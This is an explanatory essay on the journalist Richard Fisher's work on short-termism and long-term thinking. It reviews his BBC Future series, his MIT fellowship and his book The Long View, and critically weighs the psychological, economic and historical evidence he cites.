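# Richard Fisher on long-term thinking, longtermism and existential risk

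## BBC Future and MIT: how Fisher took up the long term, 2019 to 2020

Richard Fisher is a British science journalist and editor who writes about how people and societies think about the distant future. His book *The Long View* (2023) is about short-termism, the habit of focusing so much on the present that people neglect later consequences. He is a senior editor at Aeon, an online magazine of long essays, and an honorary professor in science communication at University College London.

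Fisher studied geology at Durham University, but found he enjoyed reviewing DJ nights for a student website more than his degree. He left geology in 2002, according to Knight Science Journalism's *Meet Richard Fisher* (2020). A postgraduate degree in magazine journalism at City University of London led to New Scientist, where he worked as a news editor and a features editor, and then to the BBC. By early 2020 he had edited BBC Future, BBC.com's science, technology and health site, for five years. He also ran the BBC.com features teams as managing editor. He spent the academic year 2019–20 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a Knight Science Journalism fellow. His website lists two later fellowships, one on climate at Ohio University in 2022 and one at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole in 2026. He now mostly commissions work. Aeon's page about him, *Richard Fisher*,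 gives his main field as the physical sciences, along with essays on the psychology, philosophy and history of technology.

One of Fisher's two stated reasons for writing about the long term came from geology. The other was the birth of his daughter, who could well live to see the year 2100, as he told a literary festival audience in Guernsey, according to the Bailiwick Express.

### Some terms

Deep time is time on the scale of geology and the cosmos, from thousands to billions of years. It includes the future as well as the past, though most people find the past easier to contemplate. Gizmodo quotes the philosopher J. L. Schellenberg, who thinks this unbalances our outlook and that we should practise thinking about the deep future.

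Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Some members put present poverty and disease first, while others care most about the very long-term future.

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A University of Copenhagen glossary entry traces it to a small group of moral philosophers, most of them at Oxford. The word dates from about 2017, but the ideas are older. *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, points back to Nick Bostrom's first paper on existential risk (2002) and Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

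An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Scientific American's *The Survival of Humanity* gives a typical list of dangers, including pandemics, asteroid impacts, nuclear war and volcanic super-eruptions. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) explained why some effective altruists think preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly more than preventing any lesser catastrophe. They believe that the value of the far future outweighs other moral considerations, and that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction.

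### The January 2019 essay

In January 2019 BBC Future published Fisher's essay "The perils of short-termism: Civilisation's greatest threat". According to the Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking, the essay begins with his daughter and the year 2100. Journalists routinely cite 2100 as a milestone, but connecting it to his daughter made Fisher notice how seldom people take the long view in daily life. He argued that this neglect is likely to have devastating effects later.

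He returned to the thought in 2023. Writing for the Intergenerational Foundation, a British charity that advocates for younger and future generations, Fisher worked out that his daughter would be 86 at the turn of the century, an age she could plausibly reach. The news stories he had come across about that date were nearly all bad, with forecasts of drowned cities, vanished species and automation that leaves people without work. People alive today may live to see that year, yet it comes up in public mainly in forecasts.

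Few institutions plan that far. According to Knight Science Journalism, Fisher is troubled by four-year political terms, three-month financial quarters and a news cycle that keeps getting shorter. His example is a politician who knows that the world is moving towards renewable energy but faces re-election in a coal-mining district. This politician understands what is coming but lacks the incentive to act on it, which suggests that a longer view would do little good unless somebody also changed what politicians gain by taking it.

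Much of the essay surveys people and projects that try to correct the problem, including the philosopher Roman Krznaric, the artist Jem Finer's Longplayer, the Future Library in Norway and the Long Now Foundation's 10,000 Year Clock. According to Fisher, they share the idea that civilisation will last only if people learn to consider the world and their descendants over much longer periods.

Fisher's survey of other people's projects acknowledges that the complaint was not new, though the ranking in his title was his addition. Stewart Brand, who created the Long Now Foundation in the 1990s, wrote at the time that civilisation was "revving itself into a pathologically short attention span", and *The bonfire of the humanities?* quotes that line in its own case against short-term planning.

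### What "greatest threat" can mean

That ranking is odd compared with the usual lists of dangers. A nuclear war or a supervolcanic eruption is a hazard, something that happens at a particular time and does damage. Short-termism looks more like a condition, such as a weak immune system, that does harm indirectly through other things.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, treats a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of human civilisation, meaning its capacity to withstand a disturbance and stay in the same general state (Baum, 2018). Short-termism is not an event, so it cannot be a catastrophe by this definition, but it can make one more likely in two ways. It can help create the hazard, as when people burn coal or overuse antibiotics for immediate benefits and cause harm later. It can also lower resilience. Baum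 cites a 1992 estimate that put the chance of a catastrophic asteroid collision at around one in 500,000 a year. Planning habits don't change those odds, but they do affect whether anyone is watching for asteroids or has stored any food.

Fisher's circle at the BBC seems to have seen short-termism as a condition underlying other problems. The programme entry for *Long-termism*, a panel BBC Future held at the Hay Festival later that year, places it "at the root of many of the challenges we face". In 2023 the summary of an interview with Fisher, FUTURES Podcast's *The Long View w/ Richard Fisher*, still made the stronger claim that short-termism was the greatest threat to civilisation.

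On one reading, a condition such as short-termism could be the greatest threat if curing it would lower the total danger by more than removing any single hazard would. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose civilisation faces five separate hazards this century, each with a 2% chance of bringing it down, and short-termism accounts for half of each. The total danger is roughly 10%. Removing one hazard completely leaves about 8%, while curing short-termism leaves about 5%, so Fisher's title is right. Now suppose that one hazard stands at 20% and four others at 1% each, and that short-termism accounts for a tenth of the large one and half of each small one. Curing short-termism lowers the total by 4 percentage points, while removing the large hazard lowers it by 20. In that case the title is wrong, even though short-termism still makes every hazard worse.

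So the claim depends on how evenly the danger is spread and on how much of it better foresight could remove. Fisher put no figure on either in the MIT profile of February 2020 or in an interview that June. There are rival conditions too. In March 2019 Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, complained of an "institutional failure to plan long-term, and plan globally" (in the Centre's *Academia Europaea*, 2019). He added that we play down what is happening even now in faraway countries. Neglecting distant places might worsen climate change or a pandemic as much as neglecting the future does. Calling short-termism the "greatest" would require a comparison that is very hard to make, so it is safer to claim that short-termism aggravates many dangers at once and deserves attention for that reason.

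### The Deep Civilisation series

The essay opened Deep Civilisation, a series that Fisher commissioned for BBC Future. According to the launch text, which the Long Now Foundation reproduces, the series would "stand back from the daily news cycle" and explore thinking across many generations, with contributions from writers, researchers and artists.

On his blog, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who wrote the closing piece, listed 14 essays from the series. Luke Kemp asked whether we are on the road to the collapse of civilisation, and Fisher has since edited him again on that subject at Aeon. Krznaric wrote about reinventing democracy for the long term, and Tom Chatfield about how technology evolves alongside people. Other contributors wrote about the evolution of religion, the future of life on Earth, the slow progress of ethics, and whether human intelligence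 has peaked. Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation explained how to build something that lasts 10,000 years. Sandberg wrote about the greatest long-term threats facing humanity.

According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, Baum's essay for the series argues that people should weigh a possible catastrophe by its effect on humanity's long-term future as well as on those alive today, because if civilisation neither avoids the disaster nor recovers from it, "the harm could be permanent". Avoiding it or recovering could open the way to transformative technologies and expansion into space. The essay drew on *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), a paper with 14 authors, including Sandberg, that considers how present actions might alter the course of civilisation over millions, billions or even trillions of years.

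Baum (2015) acknowledged in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* that this argument has a practical weakness, because many people care only about the near future, or about themselves and their communities. Fisher avoids this difficulty by opening with his daughter, which asks the reader to care about somebody who already exists, but this also shortens the period under consideration. The prospect of a child living to 2100 is a good reason to plan eighty years ahead, but it gives people little reason to think about the year one million, so anyone who wants them to care about that needs a further argument.

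On his blog, Sandberg compared deep history to a cliff of sediment beneath our feet and the future to the sky above the Grand Canyon, which is many times deeper than the canyon. He found the deep future more disturbing because it is "moving and indefinite", though he thought this also left people some freedom to shape it.

Sandberg described the series as essays about "long-termism", and BBC Future used the same hyphenated word for its panel at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales. In both cases the word meant thinking a long way ahead, which didn't require accepting the Oxford philosophers' position. Many of the contributors thought that way without any theory of how much future lives count.

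The presenter Linda Geddes chaired the Hay panel, where Rees, Krznaric and Sophie Howe discussed how to tackle short-termism and reconsider the well-being of future generations. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *BBC Future at Hay Festival* (2019) introduces the panel by asking what our descendants will make of how we acted in 2019, and names climate change, poverty and antibiotic overuse as problems that span generations. Howe was then the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. MIT GOV/LAB, a governance research group at MIT, explains that the commissioner monitors whether the Welsh government's actions compromise the needs of people in the future. Of the three speakers, Howe had the most direct answer to the coal-country politician, because her post gave future people a representative inside government while elections went on as before.

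### A year at MIT

Later in 2019, Fisher went to MIT to study questions that the series had not pursued, including where short-termism came from, how it had become so pervasive, and whether it is part of human nature or a recent development. The last question matters for the remedy, because a society should find recently acquired habits easier to drop than evolved ones. Long Now Boston's *Richard Fisher* also lists the psychology of time among the topics he researched at MIT.

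In June 2020, near the end of the fellowship, he gave Rina Tsubaki an interim answer, published in *A scientist's opinion* (Tsubaki, 2020). He said that humans are capable of a longer view because they can travel mentally in time, from their earliest memory to the end of the universe. But he thought that psychology and cultural pressures hold this capacity back. He called these pressures "temporal stresses" and included capitalism's focus on short-term growth among them. He also thought that attitudes had shifted over history. Europeans in the Middle Ages often saw time as a cycle, and for a brief period from the 1700s some intellectuals dreamed of centuries to come. If that is right, short-termism is at least partly a product of circumstances.

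He applied the diagnosis to his own trade, telling Tsubaki that newsrooms built to report the past 24 hours are structurally unprepared for climate change, and that adding another climate story to the bulletin would not fix this. He wanted media organisations to invest in other forms of journalism and to reward reporters for looking into the deep past and the further future. He thought it was an abdication of responsibility to say that a slow story does not fit the daily agenda. Science did better in his view, since many studies run for decades and pass from one generation to the next, but he saw the same pressures in its constant demand to publish.

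Fisher made stronger claims for the long view as the year went on. In February he told Knight Science Journalism that the major problems of the century "are helped by a long-term view", and named climate change, antibiotic resistance, inequality and poverty. By June he was describing problems that "can only be solved with a longer-term mindset", and his examples were climate change, pandemics, biodiversity collapse and antibiotic resistance. He had added pandemics as Covid-19 spread around the world. He had also dropped inequality and poverty, which fit the stronger wording badly, since a government that cared only about people alive today would still have good reason to reduce them.

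Artificial intelligence is on neither list, though people around him were already naming it as a risk. Baum had counted it among the notable global catastrophic risks in 2018, and Krznaric, in the Long Now Foundation's *Six Ways to Think Long-term*, gives AI-controlled weapons as one reason to think further ahead. The omission is not very significant, because Fisher was giving an interviewer examples rather than ranking risks. He ended his June list with "and so on", though the examples that came to mind were environmental and medical.

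During the fellowship period he also started a newsletter, *The Long-termist's Field Guide*, which he later renamed *The Long View: A Field Guide*. One early instalment was a glossary. According to the Long Now Foundation's *The Vocabulary of Long-term Thinking*, he included longtermism in the Oxford sense alongside older notions such as the *longue durée*, the historians' term for slow change over centuries, and invited readers to add entries.

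Fisher told Tsubaki that he had spent much of the year thinking about what people owe to strangers who do not exist yet. He used the phrase "malignant heirlooms" for what people are passing on to them, such as the plastic in the ocean, the emissions in the atmosphere and the nuclear waste in the ground. He said he was still wrestling with how far the living are morally responsible for these.

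## The Long View (2023): why societies lose sight of the future

Fisher published *The Long View* on 30 March 2023. During his year at MIT, he had tentatively concluded that people can think far ahead but that psychology and culture hold them back, and this became the book's central argument. *Why we're trapped in short-term thinking and how to take the long view* (2023), an essay he wrote for New Scientist that month, is the most compact version. He warns that societies are becoming "time-blinkered", his word for a short-termism so embedded that nobody notices it, which he considers worse than ordinary short-termism.

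### Mental time travel

The New Scientist essay opens with Kent Cochrane, who lost the capacity for mental time travel after a brain injury in a 1981 motorcycle crash. When psychologists asked him what he would be doing the next day, he didn't know, and he described his mind as "blank" as he thought about it. In the book, Fisher draws on the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf, who thinks mental time travel was vital to human evolutionary success. Neuroscience Of's *The Psychology of Connecting to Deep Time* illustrates the idea with two early humans at the mouth of a bear's cave. One walks straight in, while the other imagines being eaten, hesitates and survives.

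People use this ability often, though mostly to think about the near future. *State of the Field*, a review of historical research on the future by Puttevils, Bischoff and colleagues, mentions a 2011 survey in which people thought about the future every sixteen minutes on average, twice as often as about the past. Many of these thoughts were about work, errands and relationships. So Cochrane's case shows that healthy people can imagine the future, but not whether evolution gave them much interest in the next century.

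To show that circumstances matter, Fisher cites several differences between groups of people. In 2017 Bettina Lamm of the University of Osnabrück and colleagues gave German and Cameroonian children the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or hold out for two. The Cameroonian children, who came from a rural farming community, were more likely to wait. In another study, children showed more restraint when they wore a green shirt and heard that green-shirt wearers wait. Fisher also cites surveys by the psychologist Geert Hofstede that found a longer-term orientation in Japan and China than in the United States and Australia, though Fisher admits that these descriptions may be stereotypes. If a shirt can change how long a child waits, impatience is not simply fixed by nature, but waiting for a sweet is very different from caring about the year 2100.

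### How the future changed

Fisher also compares centuries. When he contrasted medieval cyclical time with the 1700s for Tsubaki, he borrowed the German historian Lucian Hölscher's phrase for the change, the "discovery of the future". He wrote more about this period in a 2020 essay for MIT Technology Review, quoted at length in a Canadian blog post, The Disaffected Lib's *Navigating the Minefield of Short-Termism* (2020). The geologist James Hutton showed that the record in Scottish rocks went back millions of years, and Immanuel Kant wrote of "millions and millions of centuries" still to come. Later, Fisher writes in the book, industrialisation "opened up the possibility that the future itself could be exploited". For the most recent period he relies on the French historian François Hartog, who thinks that the West slid into "presentism", a sense that only the present exists, between the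 late 1980s and the end of the century.

Historians disagree about much of this. According to Puttevils and colleagues, Hölscher himself puts the discovery in the seventeenth century. Fisher's date is closer to that of Reinhart Koselleck, whose work Hölscher extended. Koselleck placed the change between about 1750 and 1850. In Hölscher's account, people in the Middle Ages expected harvests and wars to repeat only until the world ended, which they thought might be soon, so their view of time was not purely cyclical.

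Some medievalists reject the idea of a discovery. Klaus Oschema argues that medieval people also thought about their personal and social future in the medium term and tried to influence it, for instance through astrology. Jean-Claude Schmitt found at least four futures in medieval charters of donation: the rest of the donor's life, the regular return of masses and rents, salvation after death, and an endless series of human generations, which is further ahead than most companies look now.

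Fisher names the French Revolution among the crises that shortened people's horizons, whereas Hartog dates the West's future-oriented age from it. These historians still support Fisher's basic point that ideas about the future vary with time and place, but their differences make it harder to describe history as a steady shift from a far-sighted past to a short-sighted present.

### Temporal stresses

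In the 2020 essay Fisher listed five causes of short-termism, whose initials spell "short": salience, habits, overload, responsibility and targets. By 2023 he was sorting the causes into temporal stresses, the term he had already used at MIT for outside pressures, and temporal habits, which are mental biases that the stresses amplify.

His main example of a stress is quarterly reporting. In the early 20th century the New York Stock Exchange asked listed companies to update the market every three months, and by 1931, Fisher writes, 63% of them did. He cites studies that link the practice to less spending on research and development, fewer patents and less hiring. Arthur Kraft of City, University of London, gives him two explanations: "discipline", where the market punishes managers who invest for the long term, and "myopia", where managers cut investment in advance to please investors.

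The length of the reporting period might matter because the same expense lowers a quarter's profit by a larger percentage than a year's. Suppose a company makes a profit of £10 million a quarter and spends £2 million on a research project that will pay off in four years. The project lowers profit by 20% in a quarterly report but by only 5% in an annual one.

Studies disagree on whether frequent financial reporting reduces investment. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, studied American firms that moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970, and found a large fall in investment. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017), in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, found that Britain's quarterly requirement, introduced in 2007, had no significant effect on investment. The results may differ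 because the British rule was milder, since a company could satisfy it with a brief description of its position.

A company can also cut investment without being short-termist. *A Long Look at Short-Termism* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2014), a Credit Suisse paper, defines short-termism as choosing what appears beneficial soon at the expense of a higher payoff later. By that definition, a company that cancels a bad research project is not being short-sighted. Critics of quarterly reporting would have to show that the lost projects were worth more than whatever the company did with the money.

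Targets are a related stress. In the 2020 essay Fisher describes what the sociologist Robert Jackall called "milking the plant". A manager arrives at a factory with ambitious targets from the board and drives everyone hard. Productivity rises, and a few months later the manager hits the targets and wins a promotion. The next manager inherits unhappy workers, worn-out machinery and new short-term targets. Fisher connects this with Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Output gives a board some evidence of how well a manager runs a plant, but once promotion depends on output, the manager can raise it by skipping maintenance.

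Fisher stretches the idea further with a case from the historian Jerry Muller. When New York began publishing the death rates of heart surgeons' patients, many surgeons stopped operating on sicker people. This is a good example of Goodhart's law but a poor one of short-termism, because the harm to patients who needed an operation was immediate. A target makes people short-sighted only if the reward comes before the damage, as it did for Jackall's managers. When the reward comes first, the remedy might be to delay it while keeping the target.

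Politicians face a similar gap between reward and damage. In the 1980s David Stockman, of the Reagan administration, was unwilling to support a social security reform that would have played out over many years. He told reporters he would not spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in 2010". This is unusually direct evidence, since Stockman explained his own reasons. But like the coal-country politician, he knew what he was doing, so he was not time-blinkered in Fisher's sense.

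Fisher includes his own profession, journalism, among the stresses. In *We human beings are just flashes of sunlight on a pond*, an interview with Alina Ivan (2023) for The Psychologist, he describes going back to the BBC News page from about ten years earlier and asks how many of that day's stories mattered later. Daily news also misses slow improvements, such as the fall in global poverty over recent decades.

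### Temporal habits

Present bias is the most familiar of the temporal habits. Fisher describes it as a reluctance to delay gratification. Economists often use the term more specifically, to mean that people are less willing to wait for a larger reward when a smaller one is available immediately. For example, someone may take £100 today over £110 next week, yet prefer £110 in 53 weeks to £100 in 52, even though the extra wait is one week in both cases.

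Salience bias draws attention to whatever is loud and urgent. Fisher notes that Elon Musk's tweets attract more attention than the gradual loss of species, and that before Covid-19 disease scientists concentrated on Ebola and Zika rather than coronaviruses. He also describes "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation takes the world it grew up in as normal. Older drivers remember windscreens covered in insects after a long journey, but children don't, so they don't realise how many insects have gone.

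Psychological distance is a subtler cause. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman found that people think about nearby things in concrete detail and about remote things in the abstract, whether the distance is in space or time. In a 2008 paper they illustrated this with Bruegel's *Landscape with the Fall of Icarus*, in which a farmer ploughs in the foreground while Icarus drowns far behind him. Fisher thinks that English speakers push future people into the background when they call the future "far" or "distant", even though their own grandchildren may well live in the same town.

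He told Ivan that he therefore avoids both words when he writes about the future, though his later guide for the magazine Psyche, *How to do mental time travel*, uses "the distant future" more than once. Trope and Liberman's theory is about how people picture remote events, and it doesn't follow that dropping an adjective would make those events feel any closer.

He coins words for a similar reason. According to Resilience's *A lexicon of time* (2023), he argues that people who lack the language to talk about the long term are less likely to think about it. "Time-blinkered" names something that people may otherwise overlook. But if he means that words direct thought, that idea is much disputed, and Fisher is cautious about the evidence for it.

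### The taxi drivers

Fisher told Ivan that taxis are hard to find in New York when it rains because drivers work towards a daily target. Rain brings more passengers, so drivers reach the target early and go home when they could earn the most.

The research behind this story is *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (Camerer, Babcock and colleagues, 1997), which used three samples of drivers' records to see how working hours changed with hourly earnings. In two of the three, drivers worked significantly less on better-paid days. Among inexperienced drivers the elasticity averaged about −1, so a 10% rise in hourly earnings went with roughly 10% fewer hours. A fixed daily target would produce this pattern. A driver who wants $200 a day works ten hours when the rate is $20 an hour and eight when it is $25, and makes $400 over the two days. Working eight hours on the poor day and ten on the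 good one would bring in $410 for the same total hours.

The economist Henry Farber returned to the question with far more data in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015), which used records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more, and few cut their hours sharply. New drivers who responded less to better pay were more likely to quit, while those who stayed quickly learned to work more when pay was better. Farber did find fewer taxis on the street in the rain, but drivers' hourly earnings were no higher then, so they could not have been reaching an earnings target sooner.

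Fisher was still telling the older version eight years later. It is probably wrong, at least about rain, though targets may still play some part. *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Thakral and Tô, 2021) found that money a driver has just earned affects the decision to stop more than money from earlier in the shift. Thakral and Tô explain this by a target that adjusts during the day.

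Losing this example does little harm to Fisher's argument. The drivers chose their own targets and lost a few dollars of their own money by stopping early. The factory managers illustrate his point better, because their targets were set for them and other people paid for the damage.

### Future tense and saving

English speakers usually say that it "will rain" tomorrow. German speakers can say "tomorrow it rains", and Mandarin works in much the same way. Linguists describe both languages as having a weak future tense. The economist Keith Chen suspected that when grammar separates the future from the present, the future feels further away, so people do less to prepare for it.

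In *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior* (2013), Chen used large surveys to compare households that spoke different languages but lived in the same country and had similar incomes, education and families. Fisher reports that speakers of weak-future languages were 31% more likely to save, had 39% more wealth by retirement and were 29% more likely to exercise. He says later studies found similar correlations with environmental behaviour and with companies' willingness to save and invest in research.

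Swedish, Danish and Norwegian all have weak future tenses, but they descend from a common ancestor, and their speakers share much history besides grammar. An analysis that treats them as three independent cases overstates the evidence. In *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* (2015), Roberts, Winters and Chen himself reworked the savings result to account for how languages are related. The correlation became weaker but remained significant in a number of their tests. It was no longer significant under the strictest ones, which used data on individuals. They recommended experiments and case studies over more large surveys of this kind.

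Fisher's examples show how easily the effects of culture and grammar can be confused. Japanese and Mandarin are among his weak-future languages, and Hofstede found a longer-term orientation in Japan and China. If something else about those societies encourages saving, a researcher comparing countries could wrongly attribute the saving to grammar.

A study of children in Merano, a town in Italy's largely German-speaking province of South Tyrol, comes closer to the kind of test that Roberts and colleagues wanted. (The Psychologist prints the town's name as "Murano", which is an island in Venice.) In *Language Group Differences in Time Preferences*, Sutter, Angerer and colleagues (2018) offered 1,154 primary school children choices between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. German-speaking children were about 16 percentage points more likely to wait than Italian-speaking ones. The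 gap remained when the researchers allowed for IQ, attitudes to risk, family background and where in the town the children lived.

This design removes differences between countries, such as tax and pension systems, but it cannot separate the effect of grammar from that of upbringing. Fisher told Ivan that the children go to the same schools, which would help separate them, but South Tyrol has separate German-language and Italian-language schools. Sutter and colleagues attribute the gap to the language group, which has its own customs and teachers as well as its own grammar. Fisher calls the evidence on language "tentative" in both the essay and the interview. He told Ivan that it was hard to make strong claims, which seems right.

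If the language effect is false, Fisher loses a reason to think that better words would lead people to think further ahead, but the rest of his diagnosis does not depend on it. His account of incentives is the best-supported part, since Jackall's managers and Stockman had obvious reasons to act as they did, whatever language they spoke.

The psychological evidence has a larger gap. Most of it is about what people do for their own future selves, over minutes in the marshmallow test and decades in Chen's retirement figures, but someone can save carefully for old age and care nothing about people in the 22nd century. The incentives Fisher describes apply to future generations more easily than the biases do, because people who don't exist yet can't vote or buy shares.

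### Has short-termism grown?

When Ivan asked Fisher what had changed since the 1990s, he said there was "no simple answer". Some people blame neoliberal capitalism and others technology, and he finds it hard not to wonder about social media. He also writes in New Scientist that time-blinkered thinking has no single cause. His publisher makes a stronger claim in its description of *The Long View*, saying that technology and capitalism have "supercharged our short-termist tendencies".

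To show that short-termism has grown, Fisher would want to compare how far ahead people looked in, say, 1900 with how far they look now. He cites research from 2005 in which people's picture of the future went "dark" about 15 to 20 years ahead, but he gives no earlier figure. His best examples are also rather old. Stockman made his remark in the 1980s, Jackall published his study of managers in 1988, and most listed companies in New York were reporting quarterly by 1931. All of these come before or at the very start of Hartog's age of presentism. Short horizons are older still, if the historian Brent Shaw is right that the Romans had no conception of a deep, long-term future and that their public finances reflected this.

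Hölscher, whose phrase Fisher borrows, describes the present differently. According to the publisher's summary of Hölscher's *The Discovery of the Future*, people have extended their expectations into more and more of the future for over 300 years, and life today is "fundamentally oriented towards the future". He sees optimism and pessimism coming in waves, with high hopes in the 1890s and after the Second World War, and renewed pessimism from the 1970s.

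Hartog and Hölscher may be describing different things. Hartog's presentism partly means that the future has become a threat, "a line of shadow drawing closer". People who dread the climate of 2100 are thinking about the future but have lost hope in it. Fisher's account tends not to distinguish this loss of hope from neglect of the future.

He is more convincing when he says that short-termism now does more damage. In 2020 he wrote that people centuries ago did not have to think about today's "malignant heirlooms", although some of their civilisations did collapse after exhausting their natural resources. A medieval town council and a modern government might both plan twenty years ahead, but only the government can leave behind nuclear waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years.

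## The Long View (2023): deep time, long-lived projects and the reviews

Fisher thinks people can train themselves to take a longer view, and he treats mental time travel as an exercise. In his guide for Psyche, he suggests spending a short while each week at what he calls "temporal windows", ordinary sights that prompt people to think about a much longer stretch of time. His examples include starlight, roadworks that expose layers of tarmac and rock, and burial mounds more than 4,000 years old in Richmond Park, near his home in London. He often walked past the mounds until a friend pointed them out. People can also use the exercise to imagine the future. David Farrier, a professor of literature and the environment at Edinburgh, told Fisher about looking up at Shanghai's skyscrapers and imagining how they would decay over millions of years.

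### Deep time as a practice

In 1788, James Hutton took two companions by boat to Siccar Point, on the coast of eastern Scotland. In *The benefits of 'deep time thinking'*, Fisher (2023) describes retracing the trip for a BBC film. Hutton wanted to show his companions an unconformity, a sharp line between two sets of rock layers. The lower layers stand almost upright, and the upper ones lie across their worn-down ends. The lower set must have slowly settled as flat sediment, hardened, tilted and eroded before the upper set could form on top. About 60 million years separate the two sets, according to Ivan. One of Hutton's companions wrote that the mind "seemed to grow giddy" at looking so far back.

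Fisher calls this feeling awe and says it gives people perspective. Psychologists, he writes, have found that awe reduces rumination, encourages altruism and makes people feel more connected to one another. None of these benefits concerns the future in particular. Someone who has just realised that a human life is, as Fisher puts it, a flash of sunlight on a lake could easily conclude that nothing anyone does matters much. In his film, Fisher steers viewers away from that conclusion. He hiked to Siccar Point with Farrier, who writes about the traces people are leaving in the geological record, and the same stretch of coast has a nuclear power station and a cement works.

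Neuroscience Of's *The Psychology of The Sublime can Connect us to Deep Time* finds another link in Edmund Burke, who wrote about the sublime in the 18th century and also described society as a partnership that includes the dead and the unborn. Fisher refers to that description in *The Long View*. But Burke could have held both ideas without one leading to the other.

The writer John McPhee, who popularised the term "deep time" in the 1980s, doubted that people could fully grasp it. In his view, they think in five generations, two ahead and two behind, and are about equally overwhelmed by any span longer than a couple of thousand years. Fisher thinks this may be too pessimistic, though some of his own advice partly supports it. He recommends counting in generations instead of years, which puts someone born in the 1980s only about 17 generations from Shakespeare. This makes a few centuries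 feel short but does little to make a million years easier to grasp, so for spans that long he has to rely on awe.

### The woman in 2105

Fisher also argues that people care more readily about one future person than about a forecast. He cites an experiment in which one group received data on the global effects of climate change, and another received the same data plus the story of a woman living in 2105, burnt by the sun and itching from a swim in a polluted sea. People who had read her story were more likely to pick up environmental brochures on the way out. Fisher concludes that one person's perspective moved people more than statistics did. But as he describes it, no group received only the story, so the experiment did not test whether the story alone would work better than the statistics.

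Koessler, Heinz and Engel (2023) discuss what seems to be the same experiment, and others like it, in *Perspective-taking with affected others to promote climate change mitigation*. They say these experiments told some participants to imagine another person's feelings and others to stay neutral and objective. The samples were fairly small and consisted of students, and only one experiment measured real behaviour, by timing how long people looked at environmental material and counting the brochures they took. Later research also suggests that the neutral instruction may suppress concern people would otherwise feel, in which case imagining another person's feelings may add less concern than it appears to.

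Koessler and colleagues ran a more demanding test in April 2020. They asked 557 people in Germany to read an interview with a flood victim, who lived in either Germany or India. About half had to take the victim's perspective and write the victim a letter as a friend. The others had to stay objective and write a news report. Everyone could then give up to €5 of a €10 fee to a climate charity. Those who took the victim's perspective cared more about the victim, but they were no more likely to donate, to ask for a link to a climate petition or to support costly climate policies. The victims lived in the present, and the first peak of Covid-19 may have distorted the result, so the test doesn't refute the 2105 study. But the effect in that study, on whether people picked up a brochure, may not extend to actions that cost money.

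The results of a larger American test are more favorable to Fisher. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) assigned 7,624 adults to one of 17 short exercises or to a control group. Six exercises strengthened people's intentions to act, and all six involved thinking about the future. The most effective was imagining oneself living through a bad future that people could have prevented. Writing a letter for a child to read as an adult was a close second. Imagining a fictional character in the bad future, the exercise most like the story of the woman in 2105, also worked, but less well.

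Other results support Fisher's advice less well. He recommends picturing a hoped-for future, such as one in which a child you know turns 90 and raises a glass to something you did. In the American test, imagining a good future did not significantly strengthen intentions. The future-thinking exercises did not make climate change feel any closer either, although Fisher blames psychological distance for part of people's neglect of the future. Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. Sinclair and colleagues cite an earlier test in 63 countries that asked people to complete maths worksheets to earn donations for tree planting. None of its 11 exercises made people do more of this work, and several made them do less.

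### Cathedral thinking

Cathedral thinking means starting work that other people will have to finish, as medieval masons did. Fisher particularly admires a modern example, the Future Library in Oslo, which the Scottish artist Katie Paterson began in 2014 by planting 1,000 spruces in a forest north of the city. Each year a writer submits a manuscript that nobody may read until 2114, when the trees will supply the paper for an anthology of all 100. Margaret Atwood was the first. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), writers submit their text on archival paper, laser-printed because that lasts longer than inkjet, and the city archives hold a digital copy. The paper manuscripts are kept in locked glass drawers in a small wooden room inside the main public library. Ingleby Gallery's *Future Library* (2026) announces the artist and musician Laurie Anderson as the 13th author.

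Fisher attended the 2022 ceremony and wrote about it for BBC Future, in an article also available as Madan's *The Future Library with unreadable books*. He suggests that the yearly ritual in the forest might help the project last, as might its community, which he compares to a rope that doesn't depend on any single thread. He also likes how much Paterson has left for later trustees to decide. The forester has planted broadleaf trees among the spruces, so future custodians must choose between a neat, dark wood and a lighter, messier one. They might also change the publication date. Under the present plan, Atwood's story will be published after a century and the last author's after only a year, and Fisher wonders whether the custodians will release one book a year instead.

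A critic once suggested that the library was an elitist time capsule. Fisher replies that anyone can walk in the forest or sit in the room, and that giving to future generations doesn't require taking from people today. That is a fair defence of a small wood and a room in a library, but it doesn't apply to cutting emissions, which people alive now have to pay for.

In *What Have Future Generations Ever Done for Us?*, Cornelius Holtorf (2026) is less confident that the project will reach 2114. Holtorf, who holds a UNESCO chair on heritage futures in Sweden, went to the June 2026 ceremony, where Tommy Orange and Amitav Ghosh handed over their manuscripts. He points out that the city, the library and the forest may all change, and that the people in charge may abandon the project if it stops meaning anything to them. He suspects that the books matter less than the hope and fellowship the project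 creates now. On that view, the library could succeed even if nobody ever opens the drawers, but the beneficiaries would be people alive today.

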